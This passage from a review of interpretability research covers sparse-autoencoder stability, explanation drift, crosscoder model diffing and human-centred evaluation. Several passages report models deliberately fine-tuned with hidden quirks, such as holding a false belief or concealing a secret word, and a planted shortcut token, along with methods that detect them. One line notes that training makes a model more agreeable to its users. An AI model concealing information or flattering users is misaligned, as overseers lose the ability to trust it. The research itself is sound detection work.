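| Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.13 | – | – | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The high-level features of the temporal SAE are smoother than Matryoshka's, with no loss in explained variance or label score. Across all features, however, the temporal SAE is no smoother than BatchTopK, which is not trained for smoothness. The contrastive loss seems to have separated smooth features from less smooth ones more than it made the whole set smoother.

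This measure is better than the smoothness scores used for saliency maps because it divides by the movement of the model's activations, which allows a feature to change more when the model does. Like those scores, it still favors a feature that never changes, whatever the model does. The formula also uses only the largest ratio, so it can't distinguish a feature that switches on once, at a change of topic, from one that flickers at every token if their largest ratios are equal.

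Training also contributed to the high-level features' low score, because it rewarded them for staying similar between neighbouring tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which reuses the smoothness measure, says these features are smooth by design. Its own method goes further by adding up a feature's activations over time, and the paper acknowledges that its slow features are smooth partly by construction.

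The label scores are not enough to establish whether the steadier features are better explanations. Bhalla and colleagues used the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write and judge the labels, with no human ratings, and they warn that both steps are very noisy and depend on the judge. They also tested each feature's label on separate passages, so the scores can't show whether the feature switches on and off at the right moments.

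Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the features, provide a better argument for temporal SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on exam questions to predict each question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Probes on the temporal SAE were clearly better at the first two tasks than probes on the other SAEs, and as good or slightly worse at the third. Their success at identifying the question is less surprising, because the contrastive loss trains the features to tell one text from another. But the SAE never saw the subject labels, so its features must have picked up some of the meaning.

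The concepts an SAE finds depend on how the researchers define steadiness. In an experiment on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of the one just before it. The probes' accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11, and their accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. Both definitions are reasonable, so a finding that a concept persists for a whole paragraph may partly reflect which one the researchers chose.

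### A feature that outlasts its topic

Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, including a letter by Charles Darwin and an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm*, and plotted the most active features of the temporal SAE. Most features switched on and off at the boundaries between texts, but some stayed active into a later text unrelated to them. The researchers suggest that the language model retains information about the earlier text and that the SAE detects it.

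This could be a correct explanation or a missed change, and the SAE's design helps to decide which. Its encoder receives the activations for one token at a time and has no memory, so if a feature is still active, something in the current activations must be triggering it. Methods that average explanations across time, including *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, lack this advantage. However, the contrastive loss may have taught the encoder to respond to a faint trace of the earlier text that has no effect on what the model writes. To find out, the researchers would have to remove the trace and see whether the output changes.

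In another experiment, they did intervene on features, steering the model with 30 of them by increasing a feature's activation while the model wrote. Llama 3.3 70B then graded whether the text reflected the feature and whether it was coherent, and they checked the grading by hand. Features from the temporal SAE gave a better combination of relevance to the feature and coherence than features from the other SAEs. Ordinary features, when increased strongly, often made the model repeat a single token.

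The steering test shows that the high-level features can influence the model's writing roughly as their labels suggest, but not that the model relies on them when it isn't being steered. Bhalla and colleagues point out that the test also favours steady features, because steering usually keeps a feature active over the whole text, the pattern the temporal SAE learned in training.

Some concepts may not be steady. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that conceptual features from ordinary SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions in a text. In a patient's hospital notes, a "kidney failure" feature might be active at the creatinine result, inactive during a paragraph about the patient's family, and active again at the drug chart. A training method that rewards similarity between neighbouring tokens would discourage this pattern even if it accurately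 described the model. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* instead trains on the average of the activations over a whole passage. The resulting features describe what the passage is about without assuming anything about neighbouring tokens, but they can't show where a change occurs within it.

### Separating what the context predicts from what is new

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) give a reason to distrust the flicker of ordinary SAEs. They found that the activations of 500 earlier tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activations, and that describing the activations takes more dimensions later in a text than at the start. Ordinary SAEs account for neither finding, because their design assumes that tokens are independent and that about the same number of features is needed throughout a text.

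They prove that this can cause false changes. If activations vary in more ways than the few features an SAE may use at a time, an accurate SAE has to use different sets of features for nearly identical activations. The list of active features can then change abruptly while the model's internal state hardly changes. Bhalla and colleagues are therefore right that some of the flicker is an error, even if training the features to be steady is a debatable way to remove it.

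Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each token's activations into a predictable part and a novel part. It builds the predictable part from earlier tokens, weighted by attention, and applies an ordinary sparse code to the rest. The method reconstructs activations about as well as standard SAEs. On short stories, for example, it explained 73 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for a BatchTopK SAE.

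The researchers then tested whether the codes change at the right points. They used GPT-5 to write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events, while ordinary SAE codes were mostly dissimilar in both cases. They also used sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. The predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading, whereas the SAE codes suggested the wrong one.

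A constant code would fail the story test, so the test is more informative than a smoothness score. But the method computes the predictable part as a weighted average of the past, so that part will tend to change slowly. The method also assumes that the novel parts of successive tokens are independent, which the researchers concede may not be true. Finally, the event boundaries are a property of the story, and a model might carry information across them because the information is useful later.

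### Two training runs, two lists of features

An SAE starts from random weights, so training it again with another seed may produce different features. To compare two SAEs, researchers first have to match their features, because the same feature can be number 12 in one and number 9,000 in the other. They calculate the cosine similarity between every feature in one SAE and every feature in the other, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

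Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. Under their strict test, a feature is shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. In SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42 per cent.

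Many features remained unmatched even after more SAEs were trained. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a given SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. Some of these had convincing labels. One, whose label scored 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only that other SAE would not have known to look for this feature.

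Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Their score is the average similarity over all matched pairs:

consistency = (sum of the absolute cosine similarities of the matched decoder directions) ÷ (number of features)

This is an average, while Paulo and Belrose's figure is a share. The following invented examples, with ten matched pairs each, show how much the two can differ.

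| Similarities of the ten pairs | Average | Share at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs at 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| Six at 0.95, four at 0.575 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Four at 0.98, six at 0.68 | 0.80 | 40% |

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features in one set of SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80 to their best match in another SAE, but only 67 per cent had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other SAEs. When two SAEs are compared, an average of 0.80 is compatible with anywhere from about a third to 100 per cent of features having a match of at least 0.7.

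The choice of measure therefore explains part of the gap between 0.80 and 30 per cent. Song and colleagues also used a smaller model, a different part of the network and SAEs with 16,384 features, and their score ignores the encoder. They tried several settings for each type of SAE and reported the most consistent one. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs have less overlap, so a low figure for 131,000 features does not contradict a higher one for 16,384. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) separately reports the average similarity, the share of features with a close match and the stricter share, which makes its results easier to compare with both studies.

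The studies conflict on which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found the highest scores for TopK and BatchTopK. Paulo and Belrose, and later Gerasimov and colleagues, found that older SAEs with a penalty on active features were more stable than TopK. One possible reason is that the older SAEs in Song and colleagues' experiment had many rarely active features, which lowered the average. Rarer features were also less consistent in their TopK SAE, where the average similarity across seeds was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most frequent.

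A more stable SAE can also capture less of the model's activity. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, an SAE of the older type had almost no unstable features but explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at a similar level of sparsity.

The number of features allowed to be active at once, k, can greatly affect how many features are stable. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a small Pythia model and found that 64 per cent of the features were stable with k = 64, 56 per cent with k = 128 and 3 per cent with k = 256. With k = 256, more than two-thirds of the features never fired, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable.

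### Different features in the same subspace

Two SAEs can have no matching features and still describe the same part of the activations. Suppose one SAE has three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same space, but the highest similarity between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

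To test whether the same features would reappear across training runs, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2's activations. Each had 16,384 features, and they differed only in the random seed. For every feature in one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About 52 per cent of the features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

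They then calculated how many dimensions each group of features effectively occupies. Stable features occupied 80 to 81 per cent of the dimensions of GPT-2's activations, and unstable ones 59 to 65 per cent. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also accounted for another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did. The researchers conclude that the SAEs often find the same region of the activations but divide it differently.

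Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show that this can happen. They confined 20 of its 100 true features to a two-dimensional subspace of a 32-dimensional space. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the crowded subspace reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

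The subspaces they found are also less specific than the word may suggest. In the smallest GPT-2, whose activations have 768 numbers, 59 to 65 per cent amounts to roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. Two unrelated subspaces of that size would each capture around 60 per cent of the variance in the other by chance. The close agreement between seeds is evidence of more than chance. A classifier trained to recognise the unstable features of one SAE also worked almost as well on another, which is further evidence. But nobody can name a region with hundreds of dimensions. If the hospital's "kidney failure" feature is unstable, the doctor cannot learn which concept the model used from the fact that its subspace is reproducible.

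Instability may matter less than it appears to, because the unstable features contribute little to the SAE's reconstruction of activations. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off features and measured how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations, removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation, and 39 per cent of their labels mentioned substrings, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

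Shared subspaces could also produce false matches. If many features crowd into one region, a feature might pass the 0.7 threshold only because a different feature in the second SAE happens to lie nearby. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when the matched features were active. A stable feature's activations typically had a correlation of 0.90 with those of its best match and almost none with those of its second-best match, so the matches seem to be genuine. This doesn't refute Gerasimov and colleagues' account of the unstable features, which have no match to check.

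The same researchers found that features with close neighbours tend to be more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region can be divided up in more ways. A feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE was the best single predictor of stability. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranked them correctly about 82 per cent of the time, and a combination of six such statistics did so 87 per cent of the time. A researcher with a single SAE could use such a predictor to flag doubtful features, but someone must first train several SAEs to fit it, and it has been tested only on small models.

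### How large must a change be?

As with attributions, any claimed change in a concept must exceed the disagreement between seeds. If a January SAE and a June SAE share only 30 per cent of their features, the hospital has no evidence of a change unless January SAEs trained with different seeds reliably share more.

The same reasoning applies to single features. If "kidney failure" reappears in half of the January SAEs, its absence in June is very weak evidence of a change. The absence of a stable feature is stronger evidence, but the hospital would be checking thousands of them. If each of 8,500 stable features had a 5 per cent chance of failing to reappear, about 425 would be missing from the June SAE even if nothing had changed. If the hospital trained three June SAEs and counted only the features missing from all three, it would expect about one false alarm, provided the runs were independent.

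Using the January SAE for both months avoids the matching problem, because its features stay fixed. If the hospital has also retrained the language model, though, the old SAE may no longer fit it. The choice of seed also still affects the result, so the researcher could train five SAEs with different seeds in January, find the "kidney failure" feature in each, and measure how its average activation differs between the January and June notes. Changes of 12, 9, 14, 11 and 10 per cent would support the claim that the model now represents kidney failure more strongly, but changes of 12, −3, 5, −8 and 9 per cent would not. A researcher with only the first SAE would report a rise of 12 per cent in both cases.

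Anyone comparing two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has to compare their activations as well as their directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that two SAEs can have fairly similar directions and still assign different activations to the same input. The published figures may also understate how much SAEs vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave their SAEs the same data in the same order and varied only the starting weights. Lim and colleagues say that sharing the data and its order probably makes the features easier to match. A hospital that trains a new SAE in June would use new notes in a new order, so its January runs should differ in data order as well as starting weights.

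To reduce the noise, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The hospital could limit its tracking to the features in such an SAE, but it might miss a rare concept that appears in few runs.

Lim and colleagues add that two features can respond to the same text but play different roles in the model's computation. Before the hospital treats the five "kidney failure" features as one concept, it should suppress each one separately and check that the patient's risk score changes by a similar amount.

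## Does an explanation still hold after the data or the model changes?

Suppose the hospital stores the explanation of every alert from January. By June, its patients may have changed while the model stayed the same. The hospital may also have retrained the model for the same task on newer records. Or it may have fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior, for instance so that it requests a missing test instead of predicting without it.

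If only the patients have changed, the model still gives the same output for the same record, so rerunning a January record in June should give the same explanation, apart from the method's own noise. The average explanation may differ because June's patients differ. However, many attribution methods compare each patient with an average one. If the hospital recalculates that average from June's patients, the explanation of the January record will change even though the model did not.

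Retraining can change how a model reaches its predictions, and the explanations should then change too. When a hospital fine-tunes a model to alter a particular behaviour, the explanations for that behaviour should change and the rest should stay the same, unless the training had side effects. The hospital most needs the explanations to show those side effects.

In all of these cases, January's explanation is still correct for January's score. Using it to interpret June's scores would be a mistake, so the hospital should store each explanation with the version of the model it describes.

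### Old explanations of a new fraud detector

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested both drift and retraining on a public set of card transactions. The model is an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that split the data at random. A transaction that ends up alone after only a few splits gets a high anomaly score. The attribution method credits the inputs used in those splits, with more credit for splits that separate the transaction from many others.

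Ozechi trained the forest on the earliest 354,324 transactions and divided the rest into four later windows of 59,054 each. In each window, 54 to 70 per cent of the 376 inputs had a significantly different distribution from the training period. He tested for changes in how the inputs related to fraud and found none, so this is drift in the inputs alone. To measure faithfulness, he replaced each transaction's five highest-ranked inputs with their medians from the training period and recorded the relative change in the anomaly score.

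For the fixed forest, that change fell from 3.49 per cent in the first window to 3.17 per cent in the fourth, a relative drop of 9.1 per cent. The rankings changed little, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring windows. Ozechi concludes that explanations can become less faithful while still looking stable.

The drop may have another cause. Over the same period, the attributions spread from the equivalent of 206 inputs to 222, and the top five's share of the total fell from 18 to 17 per cent. If the forest relied on more inputs for the later transactions, replacing any five would change the score less, even if the explanation ranked every input correctly. Comparing the explanation's top five with the five inputs whose replacement changes the score most would distinguish between the two causes.

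Ozechi then retrained the forest on all the data up to each window. He replaced the five inputs ranked highest by the old forest's explanation and measured how far the new forest's score moved. He repeated the test separately with the five inputs ranked highest by the new forest's explanation.

| Window | Inputs that had drifted | Score change, new explanation | Score change, old explanation | Old ÷ new |
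|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 70% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 61% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 65% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.72 |

Replacing five random inputs changed the score by only about 0.2 per cent, so the old explanations still carried a lot of information about the new forest. But they were consistently worse than new ones, and Ozechi recommends regenerating explanations after every update.

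The gap did not widen over time, so it is doubtful that drift caused it. Isolation forests choose their splits at random, so a forest retrained on the *same* data with another seed would also differ from the original. Ozechi does not report this comparison. If that comparison also gave a ratio of about 0.75, random variation between forests would account for the whole gap.

This single-author study tested one attribution method on one dataset and one kind of model, an isolation forest. That model is not a deep network. It is trained without the fraud labels and does not adjust weights to fit them. A deep network can learn to depend on a new shortcut when retrained, so there is no reason to expect its old explanations to keep 72 to 77 per cent of their faithfulness.

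### Attributions that settle during training

A network also changes from one epoch, or pass through the training data, to the next. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, measures how much its attributions change along the way. He keeps a fixed set of examples, scores every word in them after each epoch, and ignores whether a word counted for or against the label. The change at epoch t is:

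D(t) = average over the fixed examples of [1 − rank correlation between the word scores at epochs t and t − 1]

D is 0 if every example keeps the same ranking of words and about 1 if the new rankings are unrelated to the old ones. Because the examples stay the same, any change in the scores comes from the model. But a word counts as unchanged if it switches from supporting the label to opposing it equally strongly.

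Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs to judge the sentiment of film reviews and to decide whether a sentence answers a question. He used 500 fixed examples and three seeds. D dropped early in training and then stayed low, while accuracy rose by at most about one percentage point after the third epoch.

He defines the reasoning stabilization point as the epoch at which attributions settle, and reports that it was epoch 3 in every run. The definition almost guarantees this result. Five epochs give four values of D, and the attributions count as settled at the first epoch where the average of two successive values is no higher than the median of all four. Suppose D falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The median is 0.75, the first pair averages 0.85 and the second pair averages 0.75, so the attributions count as settled at epoch 3 even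 though they are still changing a great deal. Any other steadily falling curve gives the same answer, so the curves themselves are better evidence than the stabilization point.

In a second experiment, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by adding an invented marker word that matched the correct label to the start of 80 per cent of the training examples. He left the validation examples without the marker. The marker's share of attribution peaked near epoch 3, when the attributions count as settled under the method. Accuracy at that epoch was 84 to 90 per cent, which was 1.7 to 4.6 points lower than in the runs without the shortcut. A developer who had only the run with the shortcut would have seen a respectable accuracy and no warning.

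Attributions can have a low D and still reflect a shortcut, because D measures only whether the ranking changes. If the marker ranks first at every epoch, D can be 0. Dhayalkar could see the model's reliance on the marker because he had planted it and knew which word to check. For the hospital, a low D would mean that further training is no longer changing the attributions much, but the lactate *order* could still rank first.

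### Can a model's explanations follow its behaviour?

A language model trained to explain itself raises a similar problem. Its developers collect examples of how it behaves and train it to describe that behaviour, but this training may change the behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's descriptions stay accurate as its behaviour changes.

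They used hints, as in the experiments on chains of thought, but asked about them directly: "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" To find the correct reply, they ran the model, Qwen3-8B, on each question with and without the hint. They then fine-tuned it to minimise:

loss = (error on the recorded explanations) + λ × (divergence of its ordinary answers from its original ones)

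The λ term discourages changes in behaviour but does not prevent them. On some questions the trained model answered differently from the original, so the recorded explanations no longer applied to it.

A model trained on old explanations described its current behaviour more accurately than its original behaviour, although the researchers had expected it to repeat the old explanations. On new questions, about 88 per cent of its explanations were correct for its current behaviour and 78.5 per cent for its original behaviour. Where the two behaviours conflicted, it described the current one 79 per cent of the time. This figure was 82 per cent in a task about moral verdicts on stories from Reddit and 63 per cent in one about refusing requests. Before this training, only 14 to 18 per cent of the model's explanations were fully correct.

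They next deliberately changed the model's behaviour by mixing other training data into the same run, without any explanations of it. In one experiment the extra data were nonsense questions about invented crystals, each with an arbitrary "correct" answer. The model then correctly explained its behaviour on 90.5 per cent of those questions and on 79.8 per cent of similar ones it had never seen. An earlier explainer, trained without the nonsense questions, did no better than chance at predicting the behaviour those questions had introduced in the new model. This resembles Ozechi's test of old explanations on a new model, but in a deep network.

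Four further experiments used more realistic extra data, including empathetic dialogue, which makes a model more likely to agree with its users, and examples of blunt refusals. Each time, the updated model described its own behaviour better than the earlier explainer did.

A model that predicts its own answers correctly may still produce its explanations through a different computation. To test this, Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another at many positions in the network. The positions where this changed the answer were mostly those where it changed the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.20 in the original model. The link was weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, and appeared in only one direction of copying.

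When λ was zero, the model's behaviour changed much more and the result reversed, with the explanations matching the old behaviour better than the new. This suggested that the training explanations must stay roughly true of the model throughout the run. In an experiment that controlled their accuracy directly, the effect appeared when at least 70 per cent of them were true, and the explanations collapsed at 60 per cent. But the model also learned to explain itself from another model's explanations when only 53 per cent of them matched its own at the start, although its accuracy fell to 69 per cent. Larger training steps also strengthened the effect, even though they moved the model further from its original behaviour. The researchers say their account of when the effect occurs is incomplete.

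For the hospital, the biggest limitation is that the model's behaviour changed during the explanation training. A hospital would more likely train the model to explain itself in January and fine-tune it for something else in June. The experiments don't show that the explanations would still match the model's behaviour after a later change, so the hospital should either include explanation examples in the June training or test the explanations again afterwards. Another limitation is that the model answers only about the factor it is asked about.

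### Finding what changed inside the model

Model diffing compares the internals of two models and lists the differences. Researchers developed it partly to find changes that nobody would think to ask about. A hospital could use it to look for unintended effects of an update before using the updated model in patient care.

Training a separate SAE on each version would bring in the disagreement between seeds, and the old SAE may not fit the new version because, as Barez and colleagues note, the same feature may point in a different direction. A crosscoder avoids having to match two lists by learning one list for both models. It reads the activations of both on the same text and describes them with a single set of active features, f, but gives each feature two directions, one for each model:

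old model's activations ≈ sum over features of f × (direction in old model)

new model's activations ≈ sum over features of f × (direction in new model)

If only the new model uses a feature, its direction in the old model should shrink towards zero length. Researchers therefore compare lengths:

R = (length in new model) ÷ (length in new model + length in old model)

R is about 0.5 for a shared feature and close to 1 for one that seems to belong only to the new model.

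Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features are not new at all. They compared the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with the version fine-tuned for conversation, and counted a feature as new if its direction in the base model was at most a fifth as long as in the chat model. The original type of crosscoder found 3,176 of these. Most were artefacts of the penalty that it uses to keep few features active:

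penalty = f × (length in old model + length in new model)

Suppose both models represent apologies, but the base model only weakly. Describing the base model's weak version reduces the reconstruction error only slightly, while the length of its direction adds to the penalty. Training may therefore cut that length to zero, which is called complete shrinkage and makes the apology feature look new in the other model.

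The other artefact, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is a sum. One apology feature with a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of f × 2. Two separate features, one for each model, have a total penalty of f × 1 + f × 1, which is the same. The crosscoder may therefore learn two separate features instead of one shared feature, making it look as if the update removed one concept and added another when both models represent apologies in the same way.

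To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues find the scaling factor that makes a supposedly new feature best fit the old model's activations, then divide it by the factor that best fits the new model's. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the feature is new, while one near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The same check reveals shrinkage when applied to what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction.

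They also replaced the penalty with a BatchTopK limit, which does not penalise length. Most features that this version labelled as new passed the check. They then added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. For the first few words of a reply, the half of the features that looked newest closed 50 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent. With the original crosscoder, ranking by length did not identify the features that did most to close the gap.

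Even in the better version, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the change in behaviour over whole replies as all its features did. Minder and colleagues also say that crosscoders can't distinguish a concept learned during fine-tuning from an old one that has begun to respond to different text. Barez and colleagues add that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, which makes an old concept look new, and recommend treating every supposedly new feature as a hypothesis.

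### Missed changes and false ones

Crosscoders can also miss changes that did happen. Their training rewards reconstructing both models with few features, which favors shared features because each one helps with both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, try to correct this bias by reserving some features for each model, with no direction in the other.

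Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the change on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two models. Reserving features recovered more of the 102, but usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive. They argue that a safety auditor should accept this, because overlooking a dangerous change is worse than investigating a false alarm. That is reasonable for an audit, but a hospital that wants to tell its doctors how the model's reasons have changed would first have to check each concept labelled as exclusive, since every false alarm would tell them about a change that hadn't happened.

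When the researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the reserved features included one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Increasing these features shifted the models' replies as the labels suggested, which supports the labels but is weaker evidence that the other model lacks the concept. The researchers therefore used a separate method to translate features from one model to the other and checked whether they still had the same effect. The reserved features kept their effect less often than the features that looked most exclusive in a standard crosscoder.

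Fine-tuning on a narrow topic is harder to analyse, because it may alter the activations only slightly and on few inputs. Reconstructing that small change hardly reduces a crosscoder's error, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features for other things. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) adds a training term that penalises errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and allows only the non-shared features to predict it. It also includes replies written by each model in the training text, so that the difference in behaviour appears more often.

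They tried this on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a specific quirk, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. For each model, they increased or suppressed the three features that looked most specific to the fine-tuned version. In every setting they found features that controlled the quirk, while earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects. However, simpler methods that don't use SAEs did equally well. The researchers also knew each model's quirk, which made the right feature easier to recognise than it would be after a routine update with unknown side effects.

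The cut-off used to call a feature new in one comparison may not work in another. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary network with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its components for each word. The features did not separate clearly into shared and exclusive groups, and the cut-off had to be changed.

A hospital could estimate its own rate of false alarms with a control model. It would train the January model a little further on more January notes, with no new task, and compare the two versions with a crosscoder. If the crosscoder finds 200 new features in the control model and 220 in the June model, most of the 220 probably have nothing to do with the new task.

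### Advice that stops working

Some explanations tell people what to change to get a different decision. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 20, and calculates:

score = 2 × savings in thousands of dollars + 1 × full years in the current job

An applicant with 5,000 dollars in savings and four years in her job scores 14, so the lender refuses her a loan. It tells her she would have got the loan with 8,000 dollars, which is true because 2 × 8 + 4 = 20. She saves the money and reapplies a few months later. By then the lender has retrained the model, and the weights on savings and years in the job are 1.8 and 1.3. She now scores 1.8 × 8 + 1.3 × 4 = 19.6, and the lender refuses her again.

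The advice was faithful to the old model, so no faithfulness test in the first month would have found anything wrong with it. An explanation of the refusal stays true after an update, but the advice was also a prediction about a later decision, which a different model might make. An update can also leave a doctor with outdated expectations of a model, but the doctor can see many cases and adjust, while the applicant may have spent months on a single application.

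Advice of this kind is especially fragile because the lender looks for the smallest change that would be enough. That puts the applicant exactly on the threshold, where any reduction in her score leads to a refusal. In the example, the update changed the score for her new savings and job history by (1.8 − 2) × 8 + (1.3 − 1) × 4 = −0.4. If the lender had added a safety margin and advised her to save 9,000 dollars, she would have scored 21.4 under the new model and got the loan. But she would have had to save an extra 1,000 dollars, which would have been unnecessary if the model had stayed the same.

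Advice to a rejected loan applicant can fail even if the lender doesn't update the model. The model would still accept the profile the lender described, but the applicant's other details may have changed by the time she reapplies. An input such as "income compared with other applicants" can also fall if other applicants become richer.

A lender that uses a deep network can measure how an update affects its past advice, even though it can't read the effect off the weights. Before releasing a new version, it could run every profile it advised applicants to reach in the past year through the new model and count how many would still be approved. If the new model rejects 130 of 1,000, the lender knows which applicants the update would harm. It could then honour the old advice for a fixed period by letting the old model decide those applications, or warn the applicants before they act on it. Retraining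 on the old data with several random seeds would show how many of the 130 rejections come from chance in training and how many from the new data.

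## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Even if the hospital's explanations are faithful and change at the right times, its doctors may make the same decisions as they would without them. To find out whether an explanation is useful, the hospital has to compare two groups of doctors who judge the same patients:

usefulness = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

To measure whether an explanation helps, a study should show the model's risk score to two groups and the explanation to only one of them. Suppose doctors judge 70 per cent of patients correctly from the record alone, 78 per cent when they also see the score, and 79 per cent when they see the score and an explanation. A study that compared 70 with 79 would find a gain of nine points, but the explanation added only one of them.

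Accuracy also treats a missed deterioration and a false alarm as equally bad. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies the same subtraction to any score that suits the decision. In its example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and not ordering one scores something in between.

### Four different tasks

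An explanation can help with one task and be useless for another, so each task needs its own measurement.

| Task | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model | A doctor guesses how the risk score would change if blood pressure recovered. | Share of guesses that match the model |
| Decide when to rely on it | A doctor accepts or overrides a score. | Share of patients judged correctly |
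| Find its faults | An engineer looks for inputs that the model should not be using. | Share of known faults found |
| Act on its advice | A rejected applicant saves the amount the lender named. | Share of applicants who then get the loan |

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that testing how well people guess a model's output can mislead us about how well they will decide with its help. For example, a doctor might correctly predict every score a model gives and still not know which scores are wrong.

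Results can also differ within a single task. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested attribution methods on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much a method helped people understand the model varied widely between scenarios, so a good result in one is weak evidence that the method will help in another.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

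Many researchers ask people whether they trust an explanation or find it satisfying. The answers are easy to collect, but they don't measure anything in the right-hand column of the table.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of explaining why a classifier labelled an online review as fake. The first highlighted the words that contributed most to the label, using an attribution method that traces the output back through the network. The second was a list of reasons in ordinary sentences, which a language model wrote from prompts that drew on interviews with ten people about how they spot fake reviews.

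The researchers asked 166 people to compare highlights with written reasons on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better). On average, participants preferred the written reasons on every question, with scores of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for decision support. They found the highlights confusing or arbitrary. Fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the words that influence the classifier may mean nothing to a reader, and even perfectly faithful highlights could be hard to use.

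The written reasons are easier to follow, but there is less evidence that they describe the classifier. One of them was awkward punctuation, including a missing space after a full stop. The highlighted version of the same review is in lower case and has no full stops. If that is the text the classifier received, the punctuation can't have affected its decision.

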